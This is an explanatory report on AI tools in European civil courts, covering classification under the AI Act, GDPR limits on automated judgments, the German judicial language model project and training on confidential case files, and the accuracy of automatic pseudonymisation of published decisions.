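None of the draft's examples directly covers summarising a case file, one of the most popular uses of language models in courts. The European Commission places a tool that produces chronologies outside point 8(a) if it arranges events documented in the evidence without evaluating them or drawing conclusions. In its example on transcripts, however, the Commission warns that the answer "could be different" when a system summarises or selects the key arguments.

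The difference is not always clear. A chronology of the sheep case might record that the walker passed the gate at six in the evening and the farmer found the animals in the canal the next morning. If the tool inserts "sheep leave through the gate" between these entries, that entry answers the disputed question. The tool may also leave out the photograph of the hole because the picture has no date. A summary that lists every argument under the name of the party who made it, with a page reference, could involve less judgment than that chronology.

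How the tool handles conflicting accounts and judges importance is therefore a better guide to its classification than the name of its output. A program that merges the two accounts of the escape into one story, instead of showing both and leaving the question to the judge, has interpreted the facts. The European Commission also refuses the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to systems that rank material or label it "useful" or "less useful", and choosing the *key* arguments is such a ranking.

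A provider might still argue that a summary is preparatory. Under recital 53 of the Act, the possible impact of a preparatory output on the later assessment must be very low. That may be true for a file of thirty pages, but a judge with three thousand pages will mainly read the parts that the summary covers. Unless the final guidelines provide otherwise, a ministry should plan on the basis that a tool that summarises key arguments is high-risk. A provider has a stronger case for a system that only extracts facts from repetitive claims and groups similar cases, which the Commission accepts could qualify as preparatory.

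Search has a similar problem. The Commission exempts a case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results, but classifies a tool as high-risk if it selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case. A judge can type "walker left gate open, sheep drowned, hole in fence" into either, and both may work the same way, by comparing her words with passages in the collection. In that case, the classification depends on how the provider describes the tool, and a provider who wants the exemption should not advertise it as a way to find precedents for a judge's pending case.

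### When a ministry becomes the provider

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. The deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority, has fewer. If a ministry builds a drafting tool around another organisation's language model and puts it into service under its own name, the ministry is the tool's provider and the courts are deployers. The company that trained the model has separate duties under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Fine-tuning the model does not normally transfer those duties to the ministry. Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest that they would transfer only if the fine-tuning used more than about a third of the computing power of the original training, which is far more than a justice budget could cover.

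A court can also become a provider by accident. Article 25 transfers that role to anyone who puts their name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case is the most likely in practice. For example, a court might buy an ordinary office assistant, write instructions that make it draft reasons from a case file, and offer the result to its judges. The court would then have all the duties of a provider, because it has changed a general product into a judicial one.

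The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, then requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A court should therefore check for such a clause before it buys, because it may otherwise take on the duties without the information it needs to meet them.

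The amended article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it. The rule exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models. As worded, it requires a ministry that downloads an open-weight general-purpose model (one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain and run) for such a system to have an agreement with the developer, even if the two have had no contact. It is unclear whether a published licence could serve as that agreement. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on article 25.

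### What high-risk status requires

The duties come from the Act itself, mainly articles 9 to 15 for the system and 26 and 27 for its use.

| Duty | Who bears it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and reduce them throughout the system's life |
| Data quality | Provider | Use relevant and representative data, and look for bias |
| Logs | Both | The system records events automatically; each body keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
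| Instructions | Provider | State the purpose, limits and accuracy of the system, and when it may fail |
| Human oversight | Both | The provider builds in ways to disregard or override an output; the deployer assigns competent people with the authority to do so |
| Accuracy and security | Provider | Reach an appropriate level and declare the accuracy measures |
| Registration | Both | The provider registers the system, and a public deployer registers its use |
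| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer | Assess the effects on people before first use |
| Information and explanation | Deployer | Tell people that the system helps decide about them, and explain its role on request |

The provider must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark. For justice tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A ministry that acts as provider therefore certifies its own product, and the quality of its testing depends largely on its own standards.

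The data rule is hard to apply to language models because courts rarely train the models themselves. The rule covers only testing data when developers do not use techniques that involve training a model. A ministry could argue that it trained nothing and need only choose good test cases. Someone could reply that the tool's underlying model was still trained, even if by another party. The ministry's argument is sensible, since the ministry cannot inspect the developer's training data, but the Act does not settle the question.

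The court's own main task is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies to describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often. They must also set out the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those groups, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For a drafting tool in flight-delay cases, an honest assessment would consider passengers without lawyers. The software may handle their handwritten letters less well than an airline's standard defence, so the drafts could favour the airline for reasons unrelated to the law.

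A court may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar use, and the amended article 27 lets it include or cross-refer to parts of its data protection impact assessment. The EU's AI Office will supply a template. The court must notify the supervisory authority of the results. If fifty courts copied the ministry's assessment, they would meet the duty only in form, because a family court and a commercial court put different people at risk.

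Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for the main elements of the decision and the role the system played in it. A well-written judgment already contains the main elements, but it will rarely describe the system's role unless the judge has kept track of what the tool did.

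### Supervision and judicial independence

Someone outside the court has to check compliance with these duties, which is in tension with the principle that no outsider may supervise judging. Article 74 of the Act requires each member state to assign the supervision of justice tools to its data protection authority, or to another authority appointed under comparable conditions of independence. This supervision may in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities or interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity.

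The natural way to apply this is to separate inspection of the tool from review of the case. An authority may examine the technical documentation, demand test results and order the ministry to repair a summariser that omits evidence, but it may not ask why the judge believed the farmer. Logs are harder to classify because they can contain the judge's questions to the system and the drafts she rejected, which come close to a record of her deliberation. The Act does not specify how much of them an inspector may read. Courts would be wise to keep technical events and the content of judges' queries in separate logs from the start.

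The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, exclusive authority to supervise many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council exempted systems for the administration of justice, so national authorities will still supervise a drafting tool sold to courts, even if the same company made the tool and the model.

### The dates

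The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including point 8(a). The Official Journal of the European Union published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later.

Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty, which greatly helps a ministry without an AI department. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

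If a tool goes into service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. Even without such a change, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The cut-off applies to the first unit put into service, so a ministry that introduces a drafting tool in one court in November 2027 may extend the same tool to other courts in 2028 without losing this grace period.

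Few language model tools will benefit from the grace period for long, because their developers often replace the underlying model. A new model can make different errors and be more or less accurate. The amending law does not say whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change, but it seems to be a clear example of one. A ministry that wants to keep the grace period until 2030 may therefore have to keep an outdated model, which would be bad for the parties.

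The postponement covers only the sections of the Act on classification, system requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The rules on registration and the right to an explanation are in other sections and formally apply already. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so these rules probably have no practical effect before then. Under article 4, courts must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

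### When reliance becomes an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to civil courts, and the AI Act leaves it intact. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A judgment ordering someone to pay has legal effects. The article protects only natural persons, so it covers the passenger in a flight-delay case but not the airline.

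On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice greatly weakened the argument that a judge's signature always takes a judgment outside article 22 of the GDPR. Case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied it with information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score, and that the lender took the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring court in Wiesbaden, a poor score led a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

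The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the customer could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which was not the decision-maker, or from the lender, which did not know how the score worked. A court of law differs in that the judge must give the parties her own reasons, has the whole file, and is subject to appeal. The ruling does not automatically extend to a draft judgment, but its reasoning does, because the Court looked at the part the output played in practice and not at who formally made the decision.

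Human involvement cannot take a drafting tool out of the high-risk category, because the AI Act classifies the tool by its purpose before anyone uses it. Under the GDPR, however, human involvement can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require more than a token gesture: the oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

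A judge who reads the sheep file, hears the witnesses and then uses a draft to write up her view has made the decision, even if she keeps most of the wording. Another judge approves 400 drafts in flight-delay cases in ten minutes, spending a second and a half on each. Her signature adds nothing to the software's output, and a passenger whose claim she dismissed would have a strong argument under article 22.

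Most real cases will fall between these two, and the Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself. A judge may accept 98% of the drafts in routine cases because 98% of them are right. Better evidence is whether she had time to read the file and whether she catches the drafts that are wrong.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions where national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. German procedural law, for example, permits machine processing of payment orders, which a debtor can stop with a simple objection. Only the legislature can give such authorisation, so a court cannot create it by installing a tool whose output judges come to approve out of habit.

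## Choosing a model and running it on confidential case files

The GDPR also affects where a court may send its files. A civil case file can contain medical reports, bank statements and witnesses' addresses, and a language model must receive a document's text to summarise it. When a court chooses a model, it therefore also decides whose computers will receive those documents.

### Three ways to run a model

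The simplest option is to contract with a commercial provider. The court's software sends the text to the provider, whose computers run the model and return the answer. Alternatively, the court can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines or those of the state's IT service. It can also train such a model further on judgments and case files, which is called fine-tuning. Few courts could afford to develop a model from scratch, which can cost tens of millions according to the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts.

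| | Commercial service | Open-weight model, unchanged | Open-weight model, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The provider receives the text, so protection depends on its security and the contract | The text stays on machines the justice system controls | The same in use, but training requires many files and the model may retain parts of them |
| Quality | Access to the strongest models | Usually somewhat behind the strongest | May improve on the trained tasks |
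| Cost | Fees, but little hardware | Specialised processors, a data centre and staff | The same, plus annotation, legal advice and retraining for each new base model |
| Dependence | High, for price, terms and availability | Low for the model, often high for the software around it | The same, plus dependence on the few people who trained it |
| Who can change the model | The provider, within the contract | The court's IT service | The court's IT service and its research partners |

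The German court presidents reject commercial cloud services for judicial data. They argue that the justice system must decide for itself where its data goes and who can see it, and that a closed environment under someone else's control is incompatible with judicial independence and the right to be heard.

The law on confidentiality is less absolute than this. The GDPR lets a public body engage an outside processor under a suitable contract, and German courts already use such services for some work. The presidents' own survey lists DeepL at the higher regional courts in Frankfurt and Celle, and a test of Microsoft Copilot for administrative work in the Nuremberg district. The argument from independence is harder to answer. If a provider replaces its model overnight, the summaries in every pending case may change without anyone in the justice system having decided to change them. A contract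 can fix the version for a while, but providers eventually retire old models.

Running a model in-house lets the court make this decision itself, but adds infrastructure costs. The justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia expects to need a new data centre in the medium term, partly because of AI (Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Wie ist der aktuelle Stand bei KI-Themen in der Justiz NRW?*, 2026). The court may also still depend on a company for the software. For example, Lower Saxony leads the development of MAKI, a tool for mass claims, but the firm SINC builds it.

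This dependence is easier to manage if the court can switch models without replacing the whole tool. Mielke and Wolff note that MAKI uses several models, including one from the French company Mistral. The court presidents also advise negotiating audit rights, control of the data and a way out of the contract from the start, because an AI product is a continuing service with updates and support.

### The German judicial language model

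Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have chosen the third option. Their project, the *Generatives Sprachmodell der Justiz* (GSJ), aims to adapt an open-weight model to the work of German civil judges. The two states' justice ministries lead it, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) develops the software and the model, and the University of Cologne directs the annotation of case files. Under the 2024 agreement, the partners must deliver a working prototype and a final report. The federal government pays all development costs up to €1.875 million until the end of 2026 (Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen, *Kooperationsvereinbarung und Werkvertrag für das Vorhaben Generatives Sprachmodell der Justiz (GSJ)*, 2024).

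According to TUM's project page, *Generative Language Model for the Judiciary (GSJ)*, the project's whole design follows from the need to keep court files confidential. The files contain highly sensitive personal data that courts cannot give to outside companies, so the model has to run on the state justice administrations' own computers, which rules out the commercial models that dominate legal AI.

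In early 2025, the partners surveyed judges and held a workshop with about 30 of them in Nuremberg to choose the tasks. They settled on a draft of the factual part of a judgment and a timeline covering the events and the proceedings. They also plan a table that sets the parties' accounts side by side and marks the disputed points. The first files come from tenancy and traffic cases. The partners excluded criminal, family and medical liability cases because they are too sensitive.

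TUM is building an agent to do this work. An agent is a program in which the model chooses each step, such as opening a document or running a search, based on the result of the previous one. TUM's agent is supposed to work through the electronic file as a judge would. The developers are also experimenting with functions that search for precedents and retrieve particular versions of a statute.

North Rhine-Westphalia began sending files to TUM after the partners signed a data protection agreement in autumn 2025. About 10,000 files are available, and Bavaria was due to add more. Since late 2025, six law graduates have been annotating them under Cologne's supervision, splitting a judge's work on each file into steps and recording each step. They follow the *Relationstechnik*, the German method of comparing both parties' accounts and testing whether the claim would succeed on each. At two files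 per person per working day, the six would need almost four years to annotate all 10,000, so the project will probably annotate only a selection.

The original plan was to try out the model in the first three quarters of 2026. On 24 April 2026, the Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen reported that the developers had not yet trained it. TUM had instead connected its prototype to a large, unmodified open-weight model and demonstrated the prototype to the partners on real files. The ministry called the first results promising but gave no figures. Training was to begin once the partners had checked that automatic removal of names and other identifiers worked on case files.

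There is little evidence that the project has caught up since then. In an October interview with beck-aktuell (*Zu viel Doppelarbeit und Doppelausgaben*, 2026), the former federal justice minister Brigitte Zypries says that the two states are training their own model and cites this as an example of uncoordinated work among the German states. TUM lists several research papers from 2026, including a benchmark for legal timelines and a study of how models confuse versions of a statute from different dates. These may help build and test the tool, but no results from testing it in a court had appeared by 5 December. The federal programme that funds GSJ ends this year, but the government plans to keep supporting AI in the courts under a new three-year programme (Bundesregierung, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2026).

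### The legal basis for training on case files

A tenant gives the court her medical report so that it can decide her case. Training a language model on the report is a different purpose, so the court needs a legal basis under the GDPR unless it can make the data anonymous. Bavaria's justice ministry commissioned a legal opinion on GSJ, *Training eines Sprachmodells in der Justiz* (Paal and Radtke, 2026), which concludes that the project can be lawful, mainly because the finished model need not contain personal data.

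The project removes identifiers with a tool from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. The tool catches 94–96% of direct identifiers in judgments, such as names and addresses, and 68–96% of other details, such as case numbers and places. Paal and Radtke think this is too low to count as anonymisation, for which they would expect a tool to catch 99–100% of direct identifiers. If each of 10,000 files mentioned names and addresses fifty times, a tool that caught 95% of them would leave 25,000 in the training data.

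Paal and Radtke argue that training can close this gap. They consider it unlikely that a model's parameters would clearly represent a whole name, which usually consists of several tokens. Their conclusion depends on a number of safeguards:

- The tool must catch roughly 90% or more of the direct identifiers in case files.
- Staff must remove or manually anonymise especially sensitive documents, such as psychological reports and files from the public prosecutor.
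- They must also check passages that occur many times in the training data, because a model is more likely to memorise these.
- Technical and organisational measures must make it unlikely that anyone could identify a person from other details. These might include restricting access to justice staff and filtering out names that do not appear in the file the judge is working on.

Some of these safeguards protect the system around the model but not the model itself. Under the opinion's reading of the GDPR, whether indirect details identify someone depends partly on who can access them and what means whoever has access is likely to use. The same parameters might therefore be anonymous on a court server but personal data on the open internet. This complicates the partners' plan to publish their technical results as open source where the law allows. Paal and Radtke have doubts about releasing the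 parameters, since anyone could then run the model without the filters. Releasing them might be justified if the developers trained the model only on judgments already anonymised to the standard for publication.

Even if the finished model is anonymous, the universities handle personal data while they prepare the files, and that work needs its own legal basis. On 4 February 2026, Baden-Württemberg's parliament added section 11a to the state's data protection act. According to the Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, the section expressly permits the use of personal data, under certain conditions, to develop, train, test, validate and monitor AI systems and models. A public body there no longer has to rely solely on the model's anonymity.

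The new section does not help GSJ because its partners are in other states. In May 2026, the German federal government was still examining whether the country needed further legislation. A court that relies on such a statute still needs the filters, because the statute does not prevent a model from reproducing a witness's address.

### Pleadings, commentaries and copyright

German judgments are free of copyright, but lawyers' pleadings and expert reports in the case file can be protected. A pleading is protected if its language, structure and argument are sufficiently individual, which the court presidents consider the normal case. Purely standardised pleadings are not protected, so a template complaint in a diesel case may be easier to use than a carefully argued one. Training a model on protected texts involves copying them, so the court needs either the author's consent or a statutory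 exception.

Paal and Radtke rely mainly on two exceptions in the German Copyright Act. Section 44a covers certain temporary copies, and section 44b covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. Authors can opt out of section 44b by reserving their rights, so the project must check pleadings for such reservations. If lawyers added one to their standard templates, the number of usable files could fall quickly.

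Paal and Radtke propose training instead on derived text formats, which are versions of a document that do not preserve the original as readable text. This would avoid much of the copyright problem but would probably make the model worse, because training a model to follow a lawyer's argument requires the text of the argument.

Legal commentaries, the article-by-article guides that German judges consult constantly, are harder to use as training data. The court presidents want to train models on them, but they are commercial products whose publishers can reserve their rights and now sell their own AI tools. C.H. Beck has become the majority owner of the legal AI company Noxtua and says it is investing more than €100 million (beck-aktuell, *In eigener Sache*, 2026). A ministry that asked such a publisher for a training licence would be asking it to help build a competitor. The ministry can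 more easily license a search tool that retrieves passages from the commentaries, though this leaves the courts dependent on the publisher.

Copyright can also affect a court that doesn't train a model. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held the operator of a language model liable for output that reproduced protected works in response to simple prompts. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte suggest that a model trained on unlawful material could no longer be used at all, since nobody can reliably remove a work from its parameters. This would put most open-weight models in doubt, because developers rarely disclose their full training data. The suggestion goes well beyond the Munich decision, which was a first-instance ruling about particular outputs. For now, a court can reduce its risk with software that compares the output with protected texts and blocks close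 matches.

### Whether courts need a specialised model

This effort is worthwhile only if further training makes a model noticeably better at judicial work. The court presidents call fine-tuning a "funktionale Voraussetzung" (functional requirement) for practical use because general models, they write, do not adequately represent legal terminology and the strict demands of subsumption.

The presidents cite no study for this claim, and other German evidence suggests otherwise. Germany told the CCJE that its states consider existing models' command of language adequate. The GSJ prototype produced its promising first results with a general model. Even the GSJ project does not assume the claim is true, since Paal and Radtke describe the effect of training on performance as a central question the project is meant to answer.

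The presidents' claim also combines two abilities, handling legal terminology and performing subsumption. The claim is weaker for terminology, because general models have learned from the many statutes and published judgments available. Subsumption, which means applying a provision to the facts of a case, is harder, and benchmarks for German law now test it directly. But a model may apply a provision badly because it was given the wrong version of it or a summary that omits a decisive fact, and fine-tuning would fix neither problem.

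The Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen makes a better argument for training. Court files are not public, so general models have been trained on few examples of how a judge turns several hundred pages of pleadings into an ordered account of the dispute. Training on annotated files can teach a model to do this, but clear instructions and a few examples in the prompt might work too, for much less money.

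Researchers are also looking for ways to train models without real case files. Bashir and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models for German law on synthetic data generated by a program. Such work can show that training improves a model. To justify the expense, a court would also need to know whether the trained model beats the best general model it could run, given the same documents and a good search tool. General models have become far stronger since GSJ started in early 2023, so a court should start with an unchanged model and train it only if tests show shortcomings that instructions and retrieval cannot fix.

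Specialised training may still be worthwhile for narrow, repetitive tasks. A small model that has learned to produce one kind of table well could replace a much larger one and run on cheaper hardware. Whichever model they choose, courts can also use the annotated files they kept out of training to test later models.

### Consumer chatbots and the official alternatives

Judges can open a consumer chatbot on their phones, and nobody has reliable figures on how many do. Spain's judicial council bans judges from using these chatbots and has opened proceedings against one who used ChatGPT.

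A judge who pastes a pleading into a private account sends the parties' data to a company that has no contract with the court. Depending on the settings, the company may keep the text or use it for training. Even if she deletes the names, the remaining details can identify the parties. In the sheep case, for example, anyone in the village would still recognise the farmer.

Judges may also fail to check the answers. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte cite a survey by the consulting firm EY from the winter of 2024–25, in which only 27% of chatbot users verified the results. The survey covered the general public, and judges are probably more careful with legal questions, but they may also skip the checks when they are short of time.

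A ban is easier to follow when the court offers a comparable tool. In April 2026, North Rhine-Westphalia was giving all justice staff trial access to Beck-Chat, which uses its publisher's literature and databases to answer legal questions, and to a similar tool from the legal database juris. It had not decided whether to keep either permanently. It was also about to test NRW.Genius, a general assistant that can summarise texts and answer questions about PDF documents. The courts and other justice institutions shared 400 test places, and the presidents say the trial is for administrative work.

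None of these tools was meant for a civil judge wanting help with her own case file. MAKI can extract and summarise information from electronic files, and courts in Lower Saxony have been piloting it since late 2024. North Rhine-Westphalia's Ministry of Justice could not say when the state's courts would begin.

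## Pseudonymising judgments for publication

The public has a claim to the judgment, even though the case file stays confidential. In *Proposition de loi (n° 806) visant à l’ouverture avancée des données judiciaires*, the French parliamentary rapporteur Latombe (2025) explains why by quoting the European Court of Human Rights, which says that publicity protects litigants against secret justice that escapes public control and helps preserve confidence in the courts. Hearings are also open, but in practice only the parties and a few specialist journalists follow them. A report of the Assemblée nationale therefore concludes that real transparency depends on publishing the decisions.

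For a long time, French readers could consult little beyond the decisions of the highest courts. A law of 7 October 2016 made free electronic publication the general rule. According to its terms of reuse, the Cour de cassation now publishes the decisions of France's civil and criminal courts and must pseudonymise them first. German case law derives a duty to publish from democracy and the rule of law, but the duty covers only decisions worth publishing. *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions* (Deuber, Keuchen and Christin, 2023) reports that the official free portals carried just 2.3% of German decisions over about a decade.

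One obstacle is labour, because court staff still remove most identifiers by hand. This takes up staff the courts need elsewhere, according to *KI-Instrumente zur Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen weiterentwickeln!* (IFK, 2026), a resolution of Germany's information freedom commissioners. The pressure to publish may also grow, since the commissioners discussed a draft resolution in November 2025 calling for a duty to publish court decisions, according to their working group (AKIF, 2026).

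Courts must remove names because a judgment can reveal a debt, an illness or a broken marriage. If the sheep judgment named the walker, anyone who looked him up years later could learn that a court had found him at fault. Companies also have interests to protect, such as trade secrets and reputation.

French courts always remove the names of parties and third parties. They usually remove addresses and identification numbers too, and the judge who gave the decision can order further removals to protect someone's privacy or safety, according to *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), a presentation from AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts. The judges' union USM (2025) explains that the rule also covers anything that identifies judges and registry staff where privacy or safety is at risk. Germany has no single statute of this kind, so practice differs from court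 to court.

### From the signed judgment to the published text

Suppose the signed judgment contains this sentence: "Jean Morel of 6 rue du Canal, Vernay, a farmer and former vet, lost two black sheep on 14 March 2024."

The software first has to find everything that could identify someone. Morel's name and address are direct identifiers, because each points to one person or household. The village, his old profession, the black sheep and the date are quasi-identifiers. Many people live in Vernay and many farmers keep black sheep, but probably only one former vet does both. In a set of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) counts 1,612 direct identifiers and 19,197 quasi-identifiers, about twelve times as many.

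Many tools rely on named-entity recognition, which labels words as persons, places or organisations. This approach misses most quasi-identifiers, according to a comparison by FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (2025), a German university that has built pseudonymisation models for judgments. For example, it would detect the name "Vernay" but not the description "former vet".

Next, a rule or a person has to decide which of these details to replace. The name and address clearly should be replaced. Morel's old profession can be too, because nothing in the sheep case depends on it. But in a medical malpractice case, the result may depend on whether the doctor is a specialist, and the reasons make no sense without that fact. It is also easy to remove one detail and leave another that reveals it. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025), on matching redacted judgments to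 their originals by searching for their wording, prints a sample that hides the applicant's nationality. The sample still shows that his lawyer practises in Lublin and that his opponent is the Polish government.

The software then replaces what it has to hide. Courts do this in several ways:

| Method | "Jean Morel of Vernay" becomes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real initials | J. M. of V. | Part of the name survives and narrows the search |
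| Random initials | K. B. of T. | Labels can clash, and readers may take them for real initials |
| Role or label | the claimant, of Village 1 | Someone has to choose suitable labels |
| Blanks | ---- of ---- | Readers lose track of who did what |
| Invented names | Luc Petit of Sarzac | Readers cannot tell what is invented |

Whatever the method, each person needs the same replacement name throughout, or readers will think that the judgment refers to two different people. If the software changes dates, it has to shift them all by the same interval, so that a two-week time limit remains two weeks. The court of appeal should follow the same scheme, because if either court publishes a person's name, readers can use it to identify that person in the other court's judgment.

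A member of staff usually checks the result before the court publishes it. If someone later complains, the court can correct its own version, but other sites may already have copied the old one. *Anonymization error*, from heise online, covers a case in which a German court published a badly anonymised decision and the person concerned sued openJur, a free database that had made it accessible. The Hamburg Regional Court held that third parties should not be liable for such errors, at least when they act for journalistic purposes. The ruling protects free databases, but it makes prompt correction by the court more important. A court should therefore know who reuses its decisions and send them every correction.

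### Why 99% is not enough

Pseudonymisation is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's accuracy duties do not apply to it. A court has to set its own standard, which requires two measures. Recall is the share of a judgment's identifying mentions that the tool finds. Precision is the share of the passages it marks that are identifying mentions. If a judgment contains 40 identifying mentions and the tool marks 42 passages, 38 of them correctly, its recall is 38/40, or 95%, and its precision is 38/42, or about 90%.

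The four false alarms make the judgment a little harder to read, but the two misses may reveal the parties' identities to anyone online. Recall therefore matters more. A court still cannot ignore precision, because a tool could reach 100% recall by blacking out every word.

Even very high recall leaves many judgments with a mistake. Suppose a tool finds each mention with a probability of 99%, and its misses are independent of one another. The chance that all 40 mentions in a judgment disappear is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. For 10,000 judgments with 40 mentions each, the numbers are as follows:

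| Recall per mention | Judgments without a miss | Judgments with at least one miss, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 8,715 |
| 99% | 67% | 3,310 |
| 99.9% | 96% | 392 |
| 99.975% | 99% | about 100 |

Other fields accept lower recall. For clinical notes, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) gives about 95% as the practical benchmark and lists tools with recall from 86% to 99.6%. Hospitals often share such notes only with researchers who accept conditions, whereas anyone can read a published judgment. The computational linguist Stephanie Evert, whose team in Erlangen began working on German judgments in 2020, considers recall of more than 99% mandatory for direct identifiers (Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*).

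In reality, misses are not independent. In the heise online interview *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert describes a witness called Wiese, German for "meadow", whose name her team's system failed to recognise throughout the judgment. Suppose the 40 mentions refer to eight people, five times each, and the tool either finds a name everywhere or misses it everywhere. With 99% recall, only about 770 of the 10,000 judgments would then contain a miss, but somebody's name would appear five times in each of those. Because the same recall can expose very different numbers of people, a court should ask for the share of judgments with at least one miss, which is also how Evert measures the risk.

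The usual remedy is to have a person read the result. Evert thinks this gives false security, since people overlook things in monotonous work and pay less attention as the tool gets better. She gives no error rate for human reviewers, so her view that a well-tested tool beats them needs checking in each court. Still, the task is thankless. At 99% recall and with independent misses, the tool misses nothing in two out of three judgments. If the reviewer catches half of the missed mentions, about 1,800 of the 10,000 judgments still go online with an identifier in them, after a full working year of review at ten minutes per judgment.

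Reviewers might do better if they tried to identify the people in a decision. Deuber and colleagues suggest that staff work in pairs, with one person pseudonymising the decision and the other quickly trying to work out who is in it. This requires no special software. A second tool of a different type could also help, and the reviewer could start with the passages on which the two tools disagree. In the tests of *RAT-Bench* (2026), recall dropped sharply for tools based on named-entity recognition when a name or address appeared in a less explicit form, for example spelled out, but it dropped less for tools based on language models.

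### The tools courts use

The most informative accuracy figures come from research models. In the LeAK and AnGer projects, Evert's team fine-tuned language models to mark identifiers and sort them into categories. The team measured the models against reference texts, each prepared by six annotators and adjudicators. For local court judgments, recall for direct identifiers was 98.90% in tenancy law and 99.11% in traffic law. Overall recall was lower, at 96.05% and 97.38%, with precision of about 97%.

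Evert concludes that fully automatic pseudonymisation is feasible, but only with training or adaptation for each area of law and type of court. The lower figures in the legal opinion on Germany's judicial language model, 94–96% for direct identifiers, would fit that conclusion. A court that buys a tool with "99% recall" should therefore ask which judgments the developer measured it on.

ALeKS, the tool of Bavaria and Lower Saxony, builds on LeAK, but its accuracy may differ. The Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte list no accuracy figures for any of the German tools. Besides pseudonymising, ALeKS is supposed to write headnotes, the short statements of the legal point that appear above a published decision. In May 2026 Bavaria started "Projekt 50k", which aims to publish 50,000 decisions over the coming years using ALeKS, while central offices at the higher regional courts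 check the quality (Bitkom, 2026). That is a large number for German courts, but only about 3% of the 1.5 million judgments that Evert says they could publish each year.

JANO, which Hesse and Baden-Württemberg are developing with IBM, began as an idea at the Hanau Regional Court in 2023. It makes suggestions to support manual work, and a person makes the final decision. According to Hesse's *Präsentation des Projektes JANO* (April 2026), the version for civil cases is live in both states. The court presidents' paper from the same month still lists Hesse as a pilot at the Darmstadt Regional Court, with tests elsewhere. Berlin is at an earlier stage with KANONYM. The project partners are still examining whether, and on what conditions, the court may give a university the unredacted decisions needed to develop the tool.

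France's Cour de cassation has been designing its own software since 2019 (Cour de cassation). Spain's justice ministry offers a fully automatic tool that replaces every name, place and identification code it detects with hyphens (CEPEJ). The user can jump to each replacement, and the tool then produces a file for distribution. In the sheep case, the result might read: "---- testified that ---- had walked past the gate of ----." The hyphens reveal no initials, but the reader has to guess who saw whom. Some Swiss courts use A-Tool, a plug-in for Microsoft Word. No accuracy figures for the French, Spanish or Swiss tools had been found by 5 December.

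Niklaus and Stürmer have designed a system for Swiss rulings. One part pseudonymises rulings, and another tries to re-identify people in rulings that courts have already pseudonymised. The second part addresses a risk that recall does not measure, because a tool can find every name and still leave enough details to identify someone.

### What attackers can find out

Deuber, Keuchen and Christin asked 54 law students to identify what German courts had hidden in 50 published decisions. The researchers narrowed about 356,000 decisions down to civil and criminal cases from 2016 to 2020 of a length students could handle. The students had ordinary internet access and at most 35 minutes per decision. Since the researchers did not have the originals, they checked each answer against public sources.

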